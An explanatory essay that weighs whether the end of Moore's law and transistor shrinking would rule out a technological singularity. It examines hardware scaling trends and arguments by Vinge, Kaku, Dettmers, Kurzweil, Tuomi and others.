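# Would the end of Moore's law rule out a technological singularity?

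## What Moore's law says and what a singularity would be

Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a computer chip doubles about every two years. A transistor is a tiny electrical switch, and a modern chip does its arithmetic by turning billions of them on and off. A technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for humans to predict or control, usually because machines have begun to design better machines. People often argue that computers will eventually outthink humans because they improved exponentially for decades, and that if the exponential improvement ends, there will be no singularity. Whether the second claim holds depends a good deal on what "Moore's law" and "singularity" mean, and people use both terms loosely.

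### Moore's observation

In 1965 Gordon Moore, the research director at the chip maker Fairchild Semiconductor, made a claim that was mainly about cost. Putting more components (transistors, resistors and so on) on one piece of silicon makes each one cheaper, because they share the price of the silicon and its package. But a more crowded circuit is also more likely to contain a fatal defect, and past some point the losses outweigh the savings. So at any given time, there is a number of components per circuit that minimizes the cost per component. Moore (1965), in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*, put that number at 50 and reported that it was roughly doubling every year. He expected it to reach about 1,000 by 1970, at a tenth of the cost per component, and 65,000 by 1975.

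Moore had little evidence for his forecast. The roboticist Brooks points out in *The End of Moore's Law* that Moore's graph had only four real data points: 8, 16, 32 and 64 components for the years 1962 to 1965. Moore got his forecast of 65,536 components by doubling 64 ten more times.

The forecast held up over the next ten years. In *Progress in Digital Integrated Electronics*, Moore (1975), by then at Intel, split the roughly 65,000-fold rise since 1959 into three factors. Larger chips contributed a factor of about 20, finer lines about 32, and what he called circuit and device cleverness, meaning layouts that wasted less of the surface, about 100. Smaller features therefore contributed less than the other two factors combined. Moore thought the cleverness had almost run out, with perhaps another factor of four to come, so he lowered his forecast to a doubling every two years by the end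 of the decade.

Later writers mostly dropped the condition about cost and counted transistors. Intel's *Press Kit* partly keeps the condition, defining the law as a doubling every two years "with minimal rise in cost".

### How transistors shrink, and why that once made them faster

Chip makers print circuits with light, a process called photolithography. According to ASML's *Lithography principles*, a machine projects light through a mask that carries the pattern, and its optics shrink the image and focus it on a silicon wafer with a light-sensitive surface. The exposed areas harden or soften, depending on the surface material, according to the engineering society IEEE. The factory can then etch away or deposit material in some places and leave the others alone. A chip is built from many layers made this way.

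The smallest feature a machine can print follows from a short formula:

smallest feature = k₁ × λ / NA

Here λ is the wavelength of the light, NA measures how much light the optics can collect, and k₁ covers everything else in the process. ASML gives 0.25 as the physical minimum for k₁. Engineers can therefore print finer features by building better optics, lowering k₁ towards that minimum, or using light with a shorter wavelength. Over the decades they went from a wavelength of 365 nanometres (billionths of a metre) to 248, then 193, and by 2020 to 13.5. With the same optics and k₁, that last change would allow features 14 times finer.

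Transistors are laid out on a surface, so reducing every length by 30% cuts each transistor's area by about half (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49), and twice as many fit. Brooks calculates that after 25 doublings, the features are about 5,800 times smaller in each direction and the same silicon holds about 33.5 million times as many. He also explains why electronics could shrink this way when most technologies cannot. A half-gallon jug cannot hold a gallon, but half as much charge can represent the same yes or no in a digital switch, until hardly any charge is left.

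More transistors would have been of limited use had each gone on producing the same heat. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues (1974), in *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*, worked out how to avoid that. Take a transistor and divide all its dimensions by some factor κ. Divide the voltage by κ too, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The consequences follow in order:

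- The current falls by κ, and so does the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuit must store per volt.
- The switching delay, which is voltage × capacitance / current, falls by κ.
- The power each circuit uses, which is voltage × current, falls by κ².
- The area each circuit occupies also falls by κ², so the power per unit of area does not change.

Dennard and colleagues built devices scaled down by a factor of κ = 5 and found that voltage and current scaled much as they had predicted. In theory, a chip scaled by that factor holds 25 times as many transistors, each switching five times as fast, and runs no hotter. This is Dennard scaling, and for about three decades it made smaller transistors faster at no extra power. Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that Moore's law depended on it during that period, because a chip that kept gaining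 transistors without it would eventually melt.

The 1974 paper already described a problem with shrinking transistors. A transistor that is switched off still leaks a little current, and the voltage swing needed to shut it off properly does not shrink as the transistor does. Once transistors became small enough, designers could no longer keep lowering the voltage. *Real-Time Analysis of Unstructured Data with Machine Learning on Heterogeneous Architectures* (2025) dates the breakdown of this scaling to around 2006.

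### Four quantities under one name

While Dennard scaling lasted, nearly everything about chips improved together, and people came to call all of it Moore's law. The term is now used for at least four different quantities.

Transistor density, the number of transistors per unit of area, is the measure closest to Moore's law itself. The two are not quite the same, because a chip can also gain transistors by being larger.

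Cost per transistor is the cost of processing a given area of silicon multiplied by the area each transistor takes up, as the economist Flamm (2021) writes in *Measuring Moore's Law*. If processing costs stay flat and the area halves every three years, a transistor gets 21% cheaper each year; if the area halves every two years, it gets almost 30% cheaper. In the Intel figures that Flamm reproduces, density rose about 25-fold between 2002 and 2014, but the cost of processing each square millimetre rose two and a half times, so cost per transistor fell only about ninefold. The industry analyst Hutcheson (2025), in *Moore's Law is dead. Long live Moore's Law*, argues that processing costs now rise faster than density does, which would mean that transistors are getting more expensive as they shrink.

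Koomey reports in *Technology Review reported today on our computing efficiency trends analysis* that the energy efficiency of computing, measured in operations per joule, doubled roughly every 18 months across six decades of data. According to *Neuromorphic Computing for Low-Power Artificial Intelligence* (2026), one useful operation took about 100 joules in the 1940s and takes picojoules (trillionths of a joule) on modern AI hardware. The 1940s machines ran on vacuum tubes, so this trend began before there were transistors to shrink, although it too has been flattening lately.

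The last of the four is operations per dollar, or price-performance, which is the computing speed that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys. It depends on what transistors cost, how fast they switch and how well the chip's design uses them. The Soft Machines blog essay *Moore's Law, past and future* gives the example of Nvidia's H100, a chip built for AI. Only a fraction of the chip's gain over earlier generations came from Moore's law, and much of the rest came from more efficient ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic on them.

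These quantities don't always improve together. Intel kept introducing smaller transistors every two years until 2014, but Flamm finds that the performance of its desktop processors on standard test programs grew by only 17% to 25% a year from 2005, down from around 60% a year in the late 1990s. Someone who announces the end of Moore's law might mean any of the four, and the implications for AI differ a lot between them. People who use computers care about speed and cost, and the transistor count "in itself doesn't matter" to them, as Our World in Data's *What is Moore's Law?* (2023) puts it.

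### Three senses of "singularity"

The term "singularity" is at least as ambiguous as "Moore's law." The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) distinguished three schools of thought about the singularity, each with a modest core claim and a strong one.

Accelerating change is the view that advances in technology speed up further advances, so the coming decades will bring more change than the last few would suggest. In its strong form, progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, and forecasters can use them to estimate roughly when AI will arrive. Yudkowsky's main example of an advocate is the inventor Ray Kurzweil, whose "law of accelerating returns" extends the pattern well beyond chips. Soft Machines objects that at any time some technologies are accelerating while others are stagnating, and that no single technology improves exponentially for ever.

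The event horizon view of the singularity comes from the writer Vernor Vinge, who coined the term in this sense. Humans have been the cleverest things on the planet for as long as they have existed, and a world containing something cleverer would differ in kind from anything before it. The strong claim is that nobody can predict such a world at all. For example, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer, to know where it will move.

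An intelligence explosion, an idea Yudkowsky traces to the mathematician I. J. Good, is a feedback loop in which intelligence produces technology and, if that technology can produce greater intelligence, the improved minds can improve themselves again. The strong claim is that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size. If each led to only 0.9, a single initial advance would result in ten improvements in total (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on), and then the process would die out. If each led to 1.1, the process would never die out by itself, and the fiftieth round would bring over a hundred times as many improvements as the first.

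Yudkowsky mainly argues that the core claims support one another while the strong claims conflict, and he illustrates this with Moore's law. Someone might extend the curve past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI to predict what computers will be like in 2099. No such prediction is possible if Vinge is right, and if the strong explosion claim is right, progress would be far faster than predicted, because the researchers would by then be thinking at the speed of transistors.

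The end of Moore's law therefore affects the three senses of "singularity" differently. It counts directly against a forecast based on smooth hardware trends. The event horizon requires only that something smarter than humans comes to exist, and an intelligence explosion requires that improvements lead to further improvements. Neither definition refers to hardware, so a hardware stall would affect these two only if they turn out to need computation that the stall makes unavailable.

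### Four shapes of growth

People also use "exponential" for growth that is faster than exponential or that will soon level off. The table shows four made-up quantities that all start at 1.

| Year | Exponential | Faster than exponential | Infinite in finite time | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.25 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | 1.7 | 3.9 |
| 6 | 8 | 64 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
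| 8 | 16 | 1,024 | 5 | 13.9 |
| 10 | 32 | 32,768 | no finite value | 24.4 |

Exponential growth multiplies a quantity by the same factor in every period, as in Moore's law, which describes a doubling every two years. The curve has the same shape in year 40 as in year 10, only with larger numbers, so no point on it marks the start of a singularity.

In the next column the multiplier also grows, from ×2 to ×4, ×8, ×16 and ×32. The numbers soon become absurdly large, but they are still finite at every date.

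The "infinite in finite time" column follows the formula 10 / (10 − t), where t is the year. The first doubling takes five years, the second two and a half, the third one and a quarter, and infinitely many doublings fit into ten years. A quantity grows this way when its percentage growth rate is proportional to its size, so that doubling the quantity also doubles the rate. Some models of AI that does its own research have this feature. No physical quantity becomes infinite, so the formula must stop applying before year ten. The column is also the slowest of the four for the first eight years, so slow progress now is weak evidence against this kind of growth later.

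The S-curve has a ceiling, which is 100 in this example. For the first few years it nearly matches the exponential, and in year 4 it is at 3.9 while the exponential is at 4. By year 20 it has reached 91, while the exponential has passed 1,000. Yudkowsky's intelligence explosion would presumably turn out to be an S-curve too, since he describes it as surging upward until it reaches physical limits.

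### From the end of shrinking to no singularity

To get from chips to the conclusion that no singularity can happen, an argument needs four steps.

1. Transistors stop shrinking, so hardware stops improving.
2. Hardware stops improving, so the total amount of computation stops growing.
3. Total computation stops growing, so AI stops improving.
4. AI stops improving, so no singularity can occur.

Any of these four steps could fail. If each has an 80% chance of holding, given that the earlier ones hold, the chance that all four hold is about 41%. If any step fails, the end of Moore's law would not prevent a singularity, though something else might.

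Hardware has often improved without smaller transistors. Examples include the factor of 100 that Moore attributed to cleverness and the gains from the H100's arithmetic. It is unclear how long such gains can continue once shrinking transistors no longer adds to them. Soft Machines suggests that returns may diminish, whereas for decades the same large percentage gain was repeated.

Total computation can grow even if hardware stops improving, because people can buy more of it. Soft Machines calls this growth fundamentally linear, which assumes a fixed number of factories. For example, if the world has 10 million AI chips and its factories add 2 million a year, the stock grows by 20% in the first year but by only about 7% in the tenth. If investors keep building more factories, the growth can stay exponential until money, electricity or materials run short.

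AI can also improve on a fixed amount of computation if researchers find methods that need less of it to reach the same performance, which is a gain in algorithmic efficiency. AI researchers use the term effective compute for physical computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. If the chips stay the same and the computation required for a given result halves, effective compute doubles. Forethought's *Three types of intelligence explosion* distinguishes feedback loops in software, in chip technology and in chip production. The software loop has the shortest delays because it requires a new training run, while expanding chip production requires a new factory. Forethought thinks the software loop alone might be enough to make progress accelerate. But software research uses computation for experiments, so with a fixed stock of chips it might eventually run short.

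Whether stalled AI would rule out a singularity depends on which sense of "singularity" is meant and when the stall happens, though this looks like the safest step in the argument. AI that stalled after passing human ability would already have brought about Vinge's event horizon. Yudkowsky also allows for routes to a singularity without AI, such as brain–computer interfaces that make people clever enough to design better interfaces.

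All four steps use the word "stops", and a slowdown would support a weaker conclusion. Suppose, for illustration, that AI could take over its own improvement once effective compute reached 1,000 times its present level, which is about ten doublings. That would take 20 years at one doubling every two years and 50 years at one every five, so the slower pace would delay the threshold but not prevent AI from reaching it. If effective compute could never rise more than 100-fold, AI would never reach the threshold, and this route to a singularity would be ruled out. If the ceiling were 10,000 times the present level, the process would start, but compute could then grow only another tenfold. A limit on computing therefore rules out an intelligence explosion only if it lies below the level at which the explosion would begin, while a higher limit determines how far the explosion goes.

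## The case that a singularity needs Moore's law

Someone who thinks a singularity needs Moore's law has to argue that progress in computing will stall before AI can take over its own improvement. The strongest version of the argument is roughly that human-level AI needs a lot of affordable computation, that shrinking transistors made computation cheap enough to get this far, and that nothing else can cut its price as much for as long. If the shrinking ends while AI is still far short of human level, the argument goes, funding and software improvements will run out before they close the gap. Sceptics usually defend only parts of this, and more often conclude that a singularity is distant or unlikely than that it is impossible.

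### Vinge's forecast and his warning sign

Vinge (1993), an advocate of the singularity, gives this view some support. *The Coming Technological Singularity* lists four routes to greater-than-human intelligence: intelligent computers, large networks that "wake up", interfaces that join people closely to machines, and biological improvements to the brain. Vinge thought the first three depended largely on better hardware, and in a later annotated version he added that the fourth does too, indirectly. Largely because hardware had improved steadily for decades, he predicted superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He wrote that he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, and as of December 2026 it could still arrive within that range.

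Vinge thought it was probably foolish to expect human-level AI on computers weaker than a brain. He allowed that a weaker machine might run a mind slowly, but he expected the software to take so much trial and error that AI would arrive only once hardware was well past the brain's power. His forecast therefore depended on how much computing a brain does, and experts disagreed widely about that. At a 1992 workshop, some participants thought the largest computers were within a factor of 1,000 of the brain. Most expected parity in ten to forty years. Others suspected that single neurons do far more computing than people generally believe. Vinge reckoned that, if so, computers might be short by a factor of as much as ten billion. If computing power doubles every two years, closing a gap of 1,000 takes 20 years and closing a gap of ten billion takes 66. Counting from 1992, hardware progress would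 have to last until 2012 on the first estimate and 2058 on the last.

Vinge also described what people would see if no singularity were coming. In the early 2000s, hardware performance would begin to level off because nobody could automate the design work that increasingly complex hardware requires. Some machines would be very powerful, but none would ever "wake up," and people would have no way to improve them further.

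In Vinge's argument, hardware stalls because machines fail to take over the design work. The stall is a symptom of that failure, not what prevents a singularity, so how much it proves depends on what else could have caused it. Suppose there is a 50% chance that machines can never automate design, and that hardware is certain to level off if they can't. If hardware also had a 40% chance of levelling off even if machines could automate design, say because transistors had reached the size of a few atoms, then a stall raises the 50% to about 71%. If hardware was bound to level off either way, a stall leaves it at 50%. A stall with an obvious physical cause is therefore weak evidence against a singularity, at least by Vinge's reasoning.

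In a later talk, *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (2007), Vinge described another way that software failures could stop hardware progress. In this scenario, ambitious software projects collapse, customers lose interest in faster machines that nobody can exploit, and manufacturers slow down, so Moore's law fails even though no physical barrier is in sight. So far, demand has grown instead. The AI chip sales that the research group Epoch AI tracks totaled about $4 billion in the first quarter of 2023 and about $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025.

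In *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005*, Vinge said that a singularity requires exponential growth to continue "at least long enough" to create humanity's successors. He never claimed that the hardware trend had to continue indefinitely. This seems to me the most defensible form of the view. It assumes that AI needs more computation to keep improving only until it reaches a threshold, and it leaves open whether the world already has enough hardware to reach that threshold.

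### Kaku's roadblock

The physicist Michio Kaku named six roadblocks to the singularity in his 2011 book *Physics of the Future*, and the end of Moore's law came first. Cannon (2011), in *Speculating Around Speculative Singularity Roadblocks*, quotes all six. With the physical reason that Kaku gives in an excerpt in insideHPC's *When Moore's Law Runs Out* (2011), the hardware argument is:

1. Computers have advanced so quickly because of Moore's law.
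2. Moore's law will slow, and might stop, around 2020 to 2025, because transistors will be so small that electrons leak out of the wires.
3. So it is unclear whether anyone can reliably calculate how fast computers will be after that.

This conclusion is about forecasting, and it assumes that the end of shrinking would stall hardware and that stalled hardware would stall computation. According to the book review *Roadblocks to the Singularity?*, Kaku expected human-level machines "close to the end of the century", and most of that delay seems to come from his other roadblocks. He thought that a computer as fast as the brain would still lack the right software, and that scientists would not finish reverse-engineering the brain until late in the century. If software holds AI back until about 2090, a hardware stall in 2025 matters only if it lasts for most of the next 65 years.

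Cannon replies that many aspects of computing have improved exponentially for years, and that even a few more decades of this would have dramatic effects. This does little to answer someone who doubts that the trend will continue. The reviewer gives a better answer, which is that the power needed for each operation was still falling, so supercomputers could keep gaining performance by running more processors in parallel even if Moore's law stopped. The brain, which by the reviewer's upper estimate performs 10¹⁹ calculations per second on about 20 watts, shows how far the power per operation could fall.

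The reviewer also expected supercomputers to reach 10¹⁹ calculations per second soon after 2020, too early for the end of Moore's law to prevent it. Epoch AI's data imply that the AI chips sold in the last quarter of 2025 alone can together perform, on paper, about 5 × 10²¹ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, 500 times the reviewer's estimate for a brain. Nobody has simulated a human brain with these chips, though the reviewer allowed until 2050 for that.

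Kaku has changed his date for the end of Moore's law. In The Register's *Moore's Law has ten years to run, predicts physicist* (2012), he expected a collapse "in about ten years or so". In 2021 he told Helena Vieira of LSE Business Review that Moore's law, which he loosely defined as a doubling of computer power every 18 months, was slowing down and would eventually collapse. Computing power per dollar was still growing around the time he first predicted for the collapse. Epoch AI finds that it grew about 49% a year for AI chips from 2023 to 2025. His milder prediction of a slowdown was safer, since Flamm's figures for desktop processors show one from 2005.

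### The S-curve argument

A more general argument, which does not depend on any date, is that improvement in a particular area of technology tends to follow an S-curve instead of shooting up towards infinity. The encyclopedia site doc.surf attributes this observation to the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig. The pattern supports the claim that chips will stop improving. But if AI itself follows an S-curve, it would level off whatever happened to transistors, and Moore's law would be irrelevant.

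I think this is right, but a ceiling rules out machines that surpass humans only if it is low enough, and its height is hard to estimate from early data. The S-curve in the earlier example has a ceiling of 100. When it reaches 3.9, it is still growing at 96% of the rate it would have with no ceiling. With a ceiling of 1,000, it would be growing at 99.6% of that rate. To tell the two ceilings apart, a forecaster would have to measure growth rates to within a few percent.

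The phrase "a particular area" also matters because one technology can level off while another takes over, as when transistors replaced vacuum tubes. Vinge's 2005 condition allows for an S-curve, because growth can stop once it has lasted long enough. Anyone arguing from S-curves that there will be no singularity needs a separate reason to think the ceiling is low.

### What a human-level AI would cost to run

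Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) try to supply such a reason, with numbers, in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*. Sanders, a research engineer at OpenAI, wrote a doctorate on ways to get past the limits of silicon transistors. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI with roughly the full range of human abilities. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders set a high bar for calling it transformative, requiring that by 2043 AI does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they take to be $25 an hour. They estimate the probability of each of ten steps, assuming the earlier ones succeed.

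| Step | Probability |
|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% |
| AGIs can learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running costs fall below $25 an hour | 16% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation does not derail progress | 70% |
| AI itself does not cause a delay | 90% |
| Wars do not derail progress | 70% |
| Pandemics do not derail progress | 90% |
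| Depressions do not derail progress | 95% |

The product is 0.4%. The lowest probability is for running costs, which is based on a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimate that a brain performs 10²⁰ to 10²¹ operations per second, and that today's hardware is about five orders of magnitude less cost-efficient. They expect hardware improvements to close at most about two of those orders of magnitude within 15 years, because transistors have no real successor and semiconductor physics limits further gains in energy efficiency. To make up the other three, an AGI would have to run on roughly a thousandth of the brain's computation. They think this is possible, and are 80% confident that the requirement lies within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction.

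In a rough calculation, a bell curve with that spread gives a 17% chance that an AGI needs a thousandth of the brain's computation or less, close to the paper's 16%, which comes from combining full probability distributions. If hardware stopped improving today, the AGI would have to run on a hundred-thousandth of the brain's computation, and the chance would fall to about 5%. If hardware improved by four orders of magnitude, a tenth would be enough, and the chance would rise to about 37%. So even on the paper's assumptions, a complete halt in hardware progress would make cheap AGI about a third as likely but would not rule it out.

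Hardware is only part of the reason their total is so low. Even if the steps for running costs and for chip and power production were both certain, the other eight steps would still multiply to only about 5%.

When a critic asked what the 60% for algorithms meant, the pair answered that the algorithms must work with realistic amounts of time and computation. But then the first step already excludes cases where AI needs absurd amounts of computation. Unless the 16% allows for this, the estimate counts the same difficulty twice.

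Their hardware forecast looks slightly pessimistic so far. They forecast a hundredfold gain in 15 years, which is about 36% a year, while Epoch AI's estimate of 49% a year would give a nearly 400-fold gain. But three years of data is too little to be sure, and 36% is at the bottom of Epoch AI's uncertainty range.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders call AGI likely and give substantially higher odds for the years after 2043. Their criteria are also stricter than an intelligence explosion requires. An AI researcher that cost $2,500 an hour and had no robot body would fail their test by a factor of 100 on price alone, but a company might still pay for it if it could design a better successor. Their 0.4% estimate is for cheap, universal automation, so the probability of a self-improvement loop could be considerably higher.

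### Dettmers on the last good GPU

The AI researcher Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, goes much further. Dettmers (2025), in *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, calls superintelligence a fantasy. He made his name by getting AI models to run on less precise numbers, which saves memory and computation, so he knows the hardware well. His argument is about GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation, and it can be set out like this:

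1. A chip has to bring data to the circuits that process it, and the cost of doing so grows with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic cheaper but memory relatively more expensive, so extra arithmetic soon goes to waste.
2. GPUs reached their best performance per cost around 2018. Later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as high-bandwidth memory and less precise numbers, and those features have run out.
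3. Linear progress needs exponentially growing resources. Better GPUs used to supply the exponential growth, and now only exponentially growing spending can.
4. Scaling up AI therefore has one or perhaps two years left.
5. A superintelligence could not escape these limits, because GPUs, the transformer (the design behind today's language models) and the systems that run the models are all close to the physical optimum.

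Dettmers's argument includes every step from stalled chips to no singularity, and its last premise is meant to rule out ways of avoiding that conclusion. But his "never" is partly about physical work, which he counts as part of AGI. He expects robots to have limited impact because data about the physical world is too expensive to collect. An intelligence explosion might not need robots, at least in its early stages.

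Numerical precision is the clearest illustration of the premise about one-off features. Going from 32-bit to 4-bit numbers takes three halvings, each of which can roughly double the speed of the arithmetic. Only two more halvings are possible before reaching a single bit, and Dettmers thinks that going below 4 bits already loses as much as it gains.

The general law about linear progress does not by itself rule out a runaway. Vinge offered a version of the law in 2005 as "Murphy's counterpoint to Moore's Law", in which the effectiveness of software rises only with the logarithm of the hardware's. Suppose that every tenfold increase in resources makes AI one point better. If resources grow tenfold every year, AI gains one point a year, which is linear progress. But suppose that better AI also makes resources grow faster, tenfold a year when AI is at one point, a hundredfold at two points and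 10,000-fold at four. Then AI goes from one point to two, four and eight in successive years, which is exponential progress.

No industry can expand 10,000-fold in a year, so physical growth would soon fall behind. The open questions are how far AI could advance before then and to what extent better algorithms could substitute for more chips. Dettmers's argument depends on the premise that everything is already close to optimal, which his critics dispute.

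The most direct reply comes from Dan Fu, who leads Together AI's work on kernels, the low-level programs that run on AI chips. In a counter-essay summarized in Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), Fu points out that state-of-the-art training runs often use only about 20% of the chips' arithmetic capacity, and running a finished model often less than 10%. He adds that today's models lag behind the hardware, because companies trained them on older chips and the newest clusters, with over 100,000 GPUs, have barely begun to show results.

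Going from 20% to full utilization would increase useful computation fivefold, or a little more than two doublings, though real systems would gain less. That could well postpone the limit that Dettmers expects within two years, but it is another gain that engineers can make only once. The low utilization might even support Dettmers, because arithmetic circuits will often sit idle if memory can't keep up with them. It is unclear how much of that idle time could be eliminated with better software.

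The two debated this in The MAD Podcast's *The End of GPU Scaling?* (2026), where Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data and Fu stressed the unused capacity. Fu also said that AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks on their own, had become good enough to help write kernels, some of the hardest programming in the field. If he's right, AI is already doing some of the optimization that Dettmers thinks can yield little more.

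The claim that GPUs peaked in 2018 also looks wrong judged by the chips' specifications. According to Epoch AI, a dollar spent on Nvidia's GB300 in late 2025 bought about 3.7 times the performance of a dollar spent on its older A100 in early 2023. Epoch AI multiplies speed by the number of bits, so lower precision doesn't inflate that figure. But the figure uses peak speeds, and Dettmers argues that memory keeps chips from reaching them.

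Dettmers's comparison with biology seems weaker to me. He argues that human brains have reached a physical limit, because a pregnant woman could not take in enough energy to feed herself and a baby with a larger brain. That limit depends on how much energy a gut can absorb, so it doesn't apply to a data centre. In the comments on the essay (2025), the reader Jeff Brower notes that a brain runs on about 40 watts while leading AI systems use megawatts. One megawatt would power 25,000 brains, so present hardware is far less efficient than physics permits. Another commenter, Dirk Bruere, objects that Dettmers ignores analog chips, which might close some of that gap.

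Some of Dettmers's own evidence suggests that AI can improve without better chips. He says the small Chinese companies Moonshot AI and Z.ai reach frontier performance with few resources, and might build the best model if they find ideas that beat scale. In *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (2026), he describes working with a small open model that solved almost none of the problems in SWE-bench, a test of fixing real software bugs. The model kept getting function names slightly wrong. Software that matched its attempts to the nearest real name raised its score to 7%, ensuring it closed its commands properly raised it to 14%, and further changes raised it to 24%. OpenAI's much stronger GPT-4o scored 25% at the time. Dettmers could fairly answer that this was catching up, since he expects AI to fill gaps in capability without extending the frontier, but the example does show that a model's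 score can depend heavily on things other than chips.

Dettmers's deadline for scaling falls between December 2026 and December 2027, so it is too early to judge. He also suggested that Google's Gemini models might signal a plateau, but AI models kept improving quickly throughout 2026. Dettmers might credit this progress to better software rather than scale. But his argument against superintelligence depends partly on AI stalling when hardware does, and that does not follow if software can keep AI improving after GPUs stop improving.

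## The case that new kinds of computing hardware will continue the trend

In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Ray Kurzweil (2001) predicted that Moore's law would end by 2019 at the latest, when transistors would be only a few atoms wide. He expected computing to keep getting cheaper anyway, because shrinking transistors was just the latest of several ways to make it cheaper, and another would take over. If he is right, the end of Moore's law would not by itself rule out a singularity.

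### Five technologies

Kurzweil plotted how many calculations per second 49 well-known calculators and computers delivered for $1,000, adjusted for inflation. The machines used five successive technologies. Electromechanical calculators tabulated the 1890 US census. A codebreaking machine in the Second World War used relays, which are switches that an electromagnet opens and closes. The computer that predicted Eisenhower's election in 1952 used vacuum tubes, and the computers used in the first space launches had individual transistors. Nearly all computers since then have used integrated circuits. Calculations per second per $1,000 rose throughout, although Moore's law applies only to integrated circuits.

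Kurzweil argues that each technology follows an S-curve, and that overall growth continues because a new technology replaces the old one as it levels off. In a talk published by the online magazine Edge, he gave the example of vacuum tubes, which engineers kept making smaller until the tubes could no longer hold a vacuum. By then, radios and other niche products already used transistors, so computer makers could switch to them. Kurzweil adds that people work harder on the next technology when they see the end of the current one coming. If so, warnings about the end of Moore's law help bring about its successor. There have been many such warnings. Kurzweil (2006) noted that the first predictions had put the end in 2002 and that Intel had since moved it to 2022.

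A common objection to extending any exponential trend is that growth eventually runs out of resources, as when rabbits in Australia run short of food and space. Kurzweil replies that technology draws on two resources, the tools earlier technology provides and human ingenuity in changing markets, and that neither is close to running out. He accepts that matter and energy limit how much computing is possible, but he doesn't expect anyone to approach that limit this century.

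### Why growth would speed up

Exponential growth makes a straight line on a logarithmic chart, but the line for Kurzweil's 49 machines curved upwards. By his count, price-performance doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and every year by 2001. He attributes this acceleration to a feedback loop in which computers help engineers design better computers. Engineers designed the first computers with pencil and paper, but by the time of the Edge talk, they set some high-level parameters and software worked out twelve levels of intermediate design.

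His model of this has two main equations:

V = a × W

yearly increase in W = b × N × V

V is the computing speed that a dollar buys, W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, N is total spending on computers, and a and b are constants. In words, better knowledge makes computing cheaper, and people gain knowledge in proportion to the computation they can afford. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that knowledge grows each year by a fraction a × b × N of itself. If spending is constant, so is that fraction, and growth is exponential. But Kurzweil assumes that spending grows exponentially too. Suppose knowledge is growing by 20% a year and spending doubles every decade. Ten years later knowledge is growing by 40% a year, and ten years after that by 80%. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. (The formula he prints for it contains a slip and gives a growth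 rate that rises only in a straight line, but his equations do imply a double exponential.)

The growth Kurzweil describes is faster than exponential but always finite. In the curve he fitted to his data, the doubling time is about four years in 1900, 2.2 years in 1950 and 1.2 years in 2000. The doubling time halves about every 57 years, so it keeps getting shorter but never reaches zero. Kurzweil writes that growth rates stay finite throughout the singularity, and that the singularity would look like a sudden break only to people with today's limited minds.

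In *Appendix L*, Bess objects that taking Kurzweil literally leads to absurdity, because progress would double in fourteen years, then in seven, and so on. If each doubling took half as long as the last, progress would indeed become infinite after 28 years. Kurzweil's equations avoid this because spending in them grows independently of computing speed.

The model does little to show that a successor to silicon will arrive. It includes no physical limits or separate technologies, so it can't represent one technology reaching its limits before the next is ready. The acceleration also comes entirely from the assumption about spending, without which growth is only exponential. Kurzweil considers his first equation cautious because, he says in Edge's *What's Your Law?* (2004), innovation is multiplicative, not additive. But the second equation assumes that a given amount of computation always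 yields the same amount of new knowledge, which might be too optimistic if the easiest improvements come first.

### Tuomi's objection

In *The Lives and Death of Moore's Law* (2002), Ilkka Tuomi, a technology researcher who had worked at Nokia, doubted that the data were exponential at all. Tuomi found that transistor counts on Intel's processors doubled about every 22 months in the first decade, every 33 months after the 80386 family appeared, and every 54 months across the first Pentium families. Some of the later jumps came from putting memory on the same chip as the processor. One version of the Celeron had 7.5 million transistors, and another introduced a couple of months later had 19 million, mostly because of the added memory.

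Tuomi also points out that a chip can be dated in more than one way. A 16-kilobit memory chip was available in 1976, but judging by the number shipped, it arguably belongs in 1983. If capacity doubles every two years, that seven-year difference changes the chip's capacity relative to the trend by a factor of about 11. Someone who can choose both the chips and their dates can therefore make very irregular progress look fairly steady.

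KurzweilAI's *Kurzweil debates 'law of accelerating returns' with Denton, Tuomi* (2003) announced that Kurzweil and Tuomi would debate at a conference that year. Kurzweil had already answered part of the criticism in his 2001 essay. He thought transistor counts were the wrong measure and preferred computing speed per dollar, which also captures improvements in design. Tuomi's evidence on prices therefore challenges him more than evidence on transistor counts does.

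Here Tuomi relies mainly on estimates by the economist Ernst Berndt and colleagues, who adjusted the price of desktop computers for improvements in quality. The adjusted price fell 18% a year from 1976 to 1989, 34% a year from 1989 to 1994 and 41% a year from 1994 to 1999. Tuomi converts these rates into halving times of 50, 28 and 24 months, and concludes that the price of computing had never halved every 18 months, as people often claimed. But he seems to have treated each annual fall as a rise of the same percentage. The correct halving times are roughly 42, 20 and 16 months. Tuomi is still right that this isn't a steady exponential, but the decline was speeding up, as Kurzweil claimed.

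A harder problem for Kurzweil is that estimates of the price decline depend so much on the method. Ariel Pakes, another economist whom Tuomi cites, estimated that computer prices fell about 17% a year from 1995 to 2000, less than half Berndt's figure for nearly the same period. At 17% a year, prices take 45 months to halve.

Tuomi also attributes the industry's growth largely to a series of new customers. Calculators, personal computers and the internet each created demand when manufacturers were in trouble. He writes that exponential growth is rare in the real world and "usually ends when it starts to matter".

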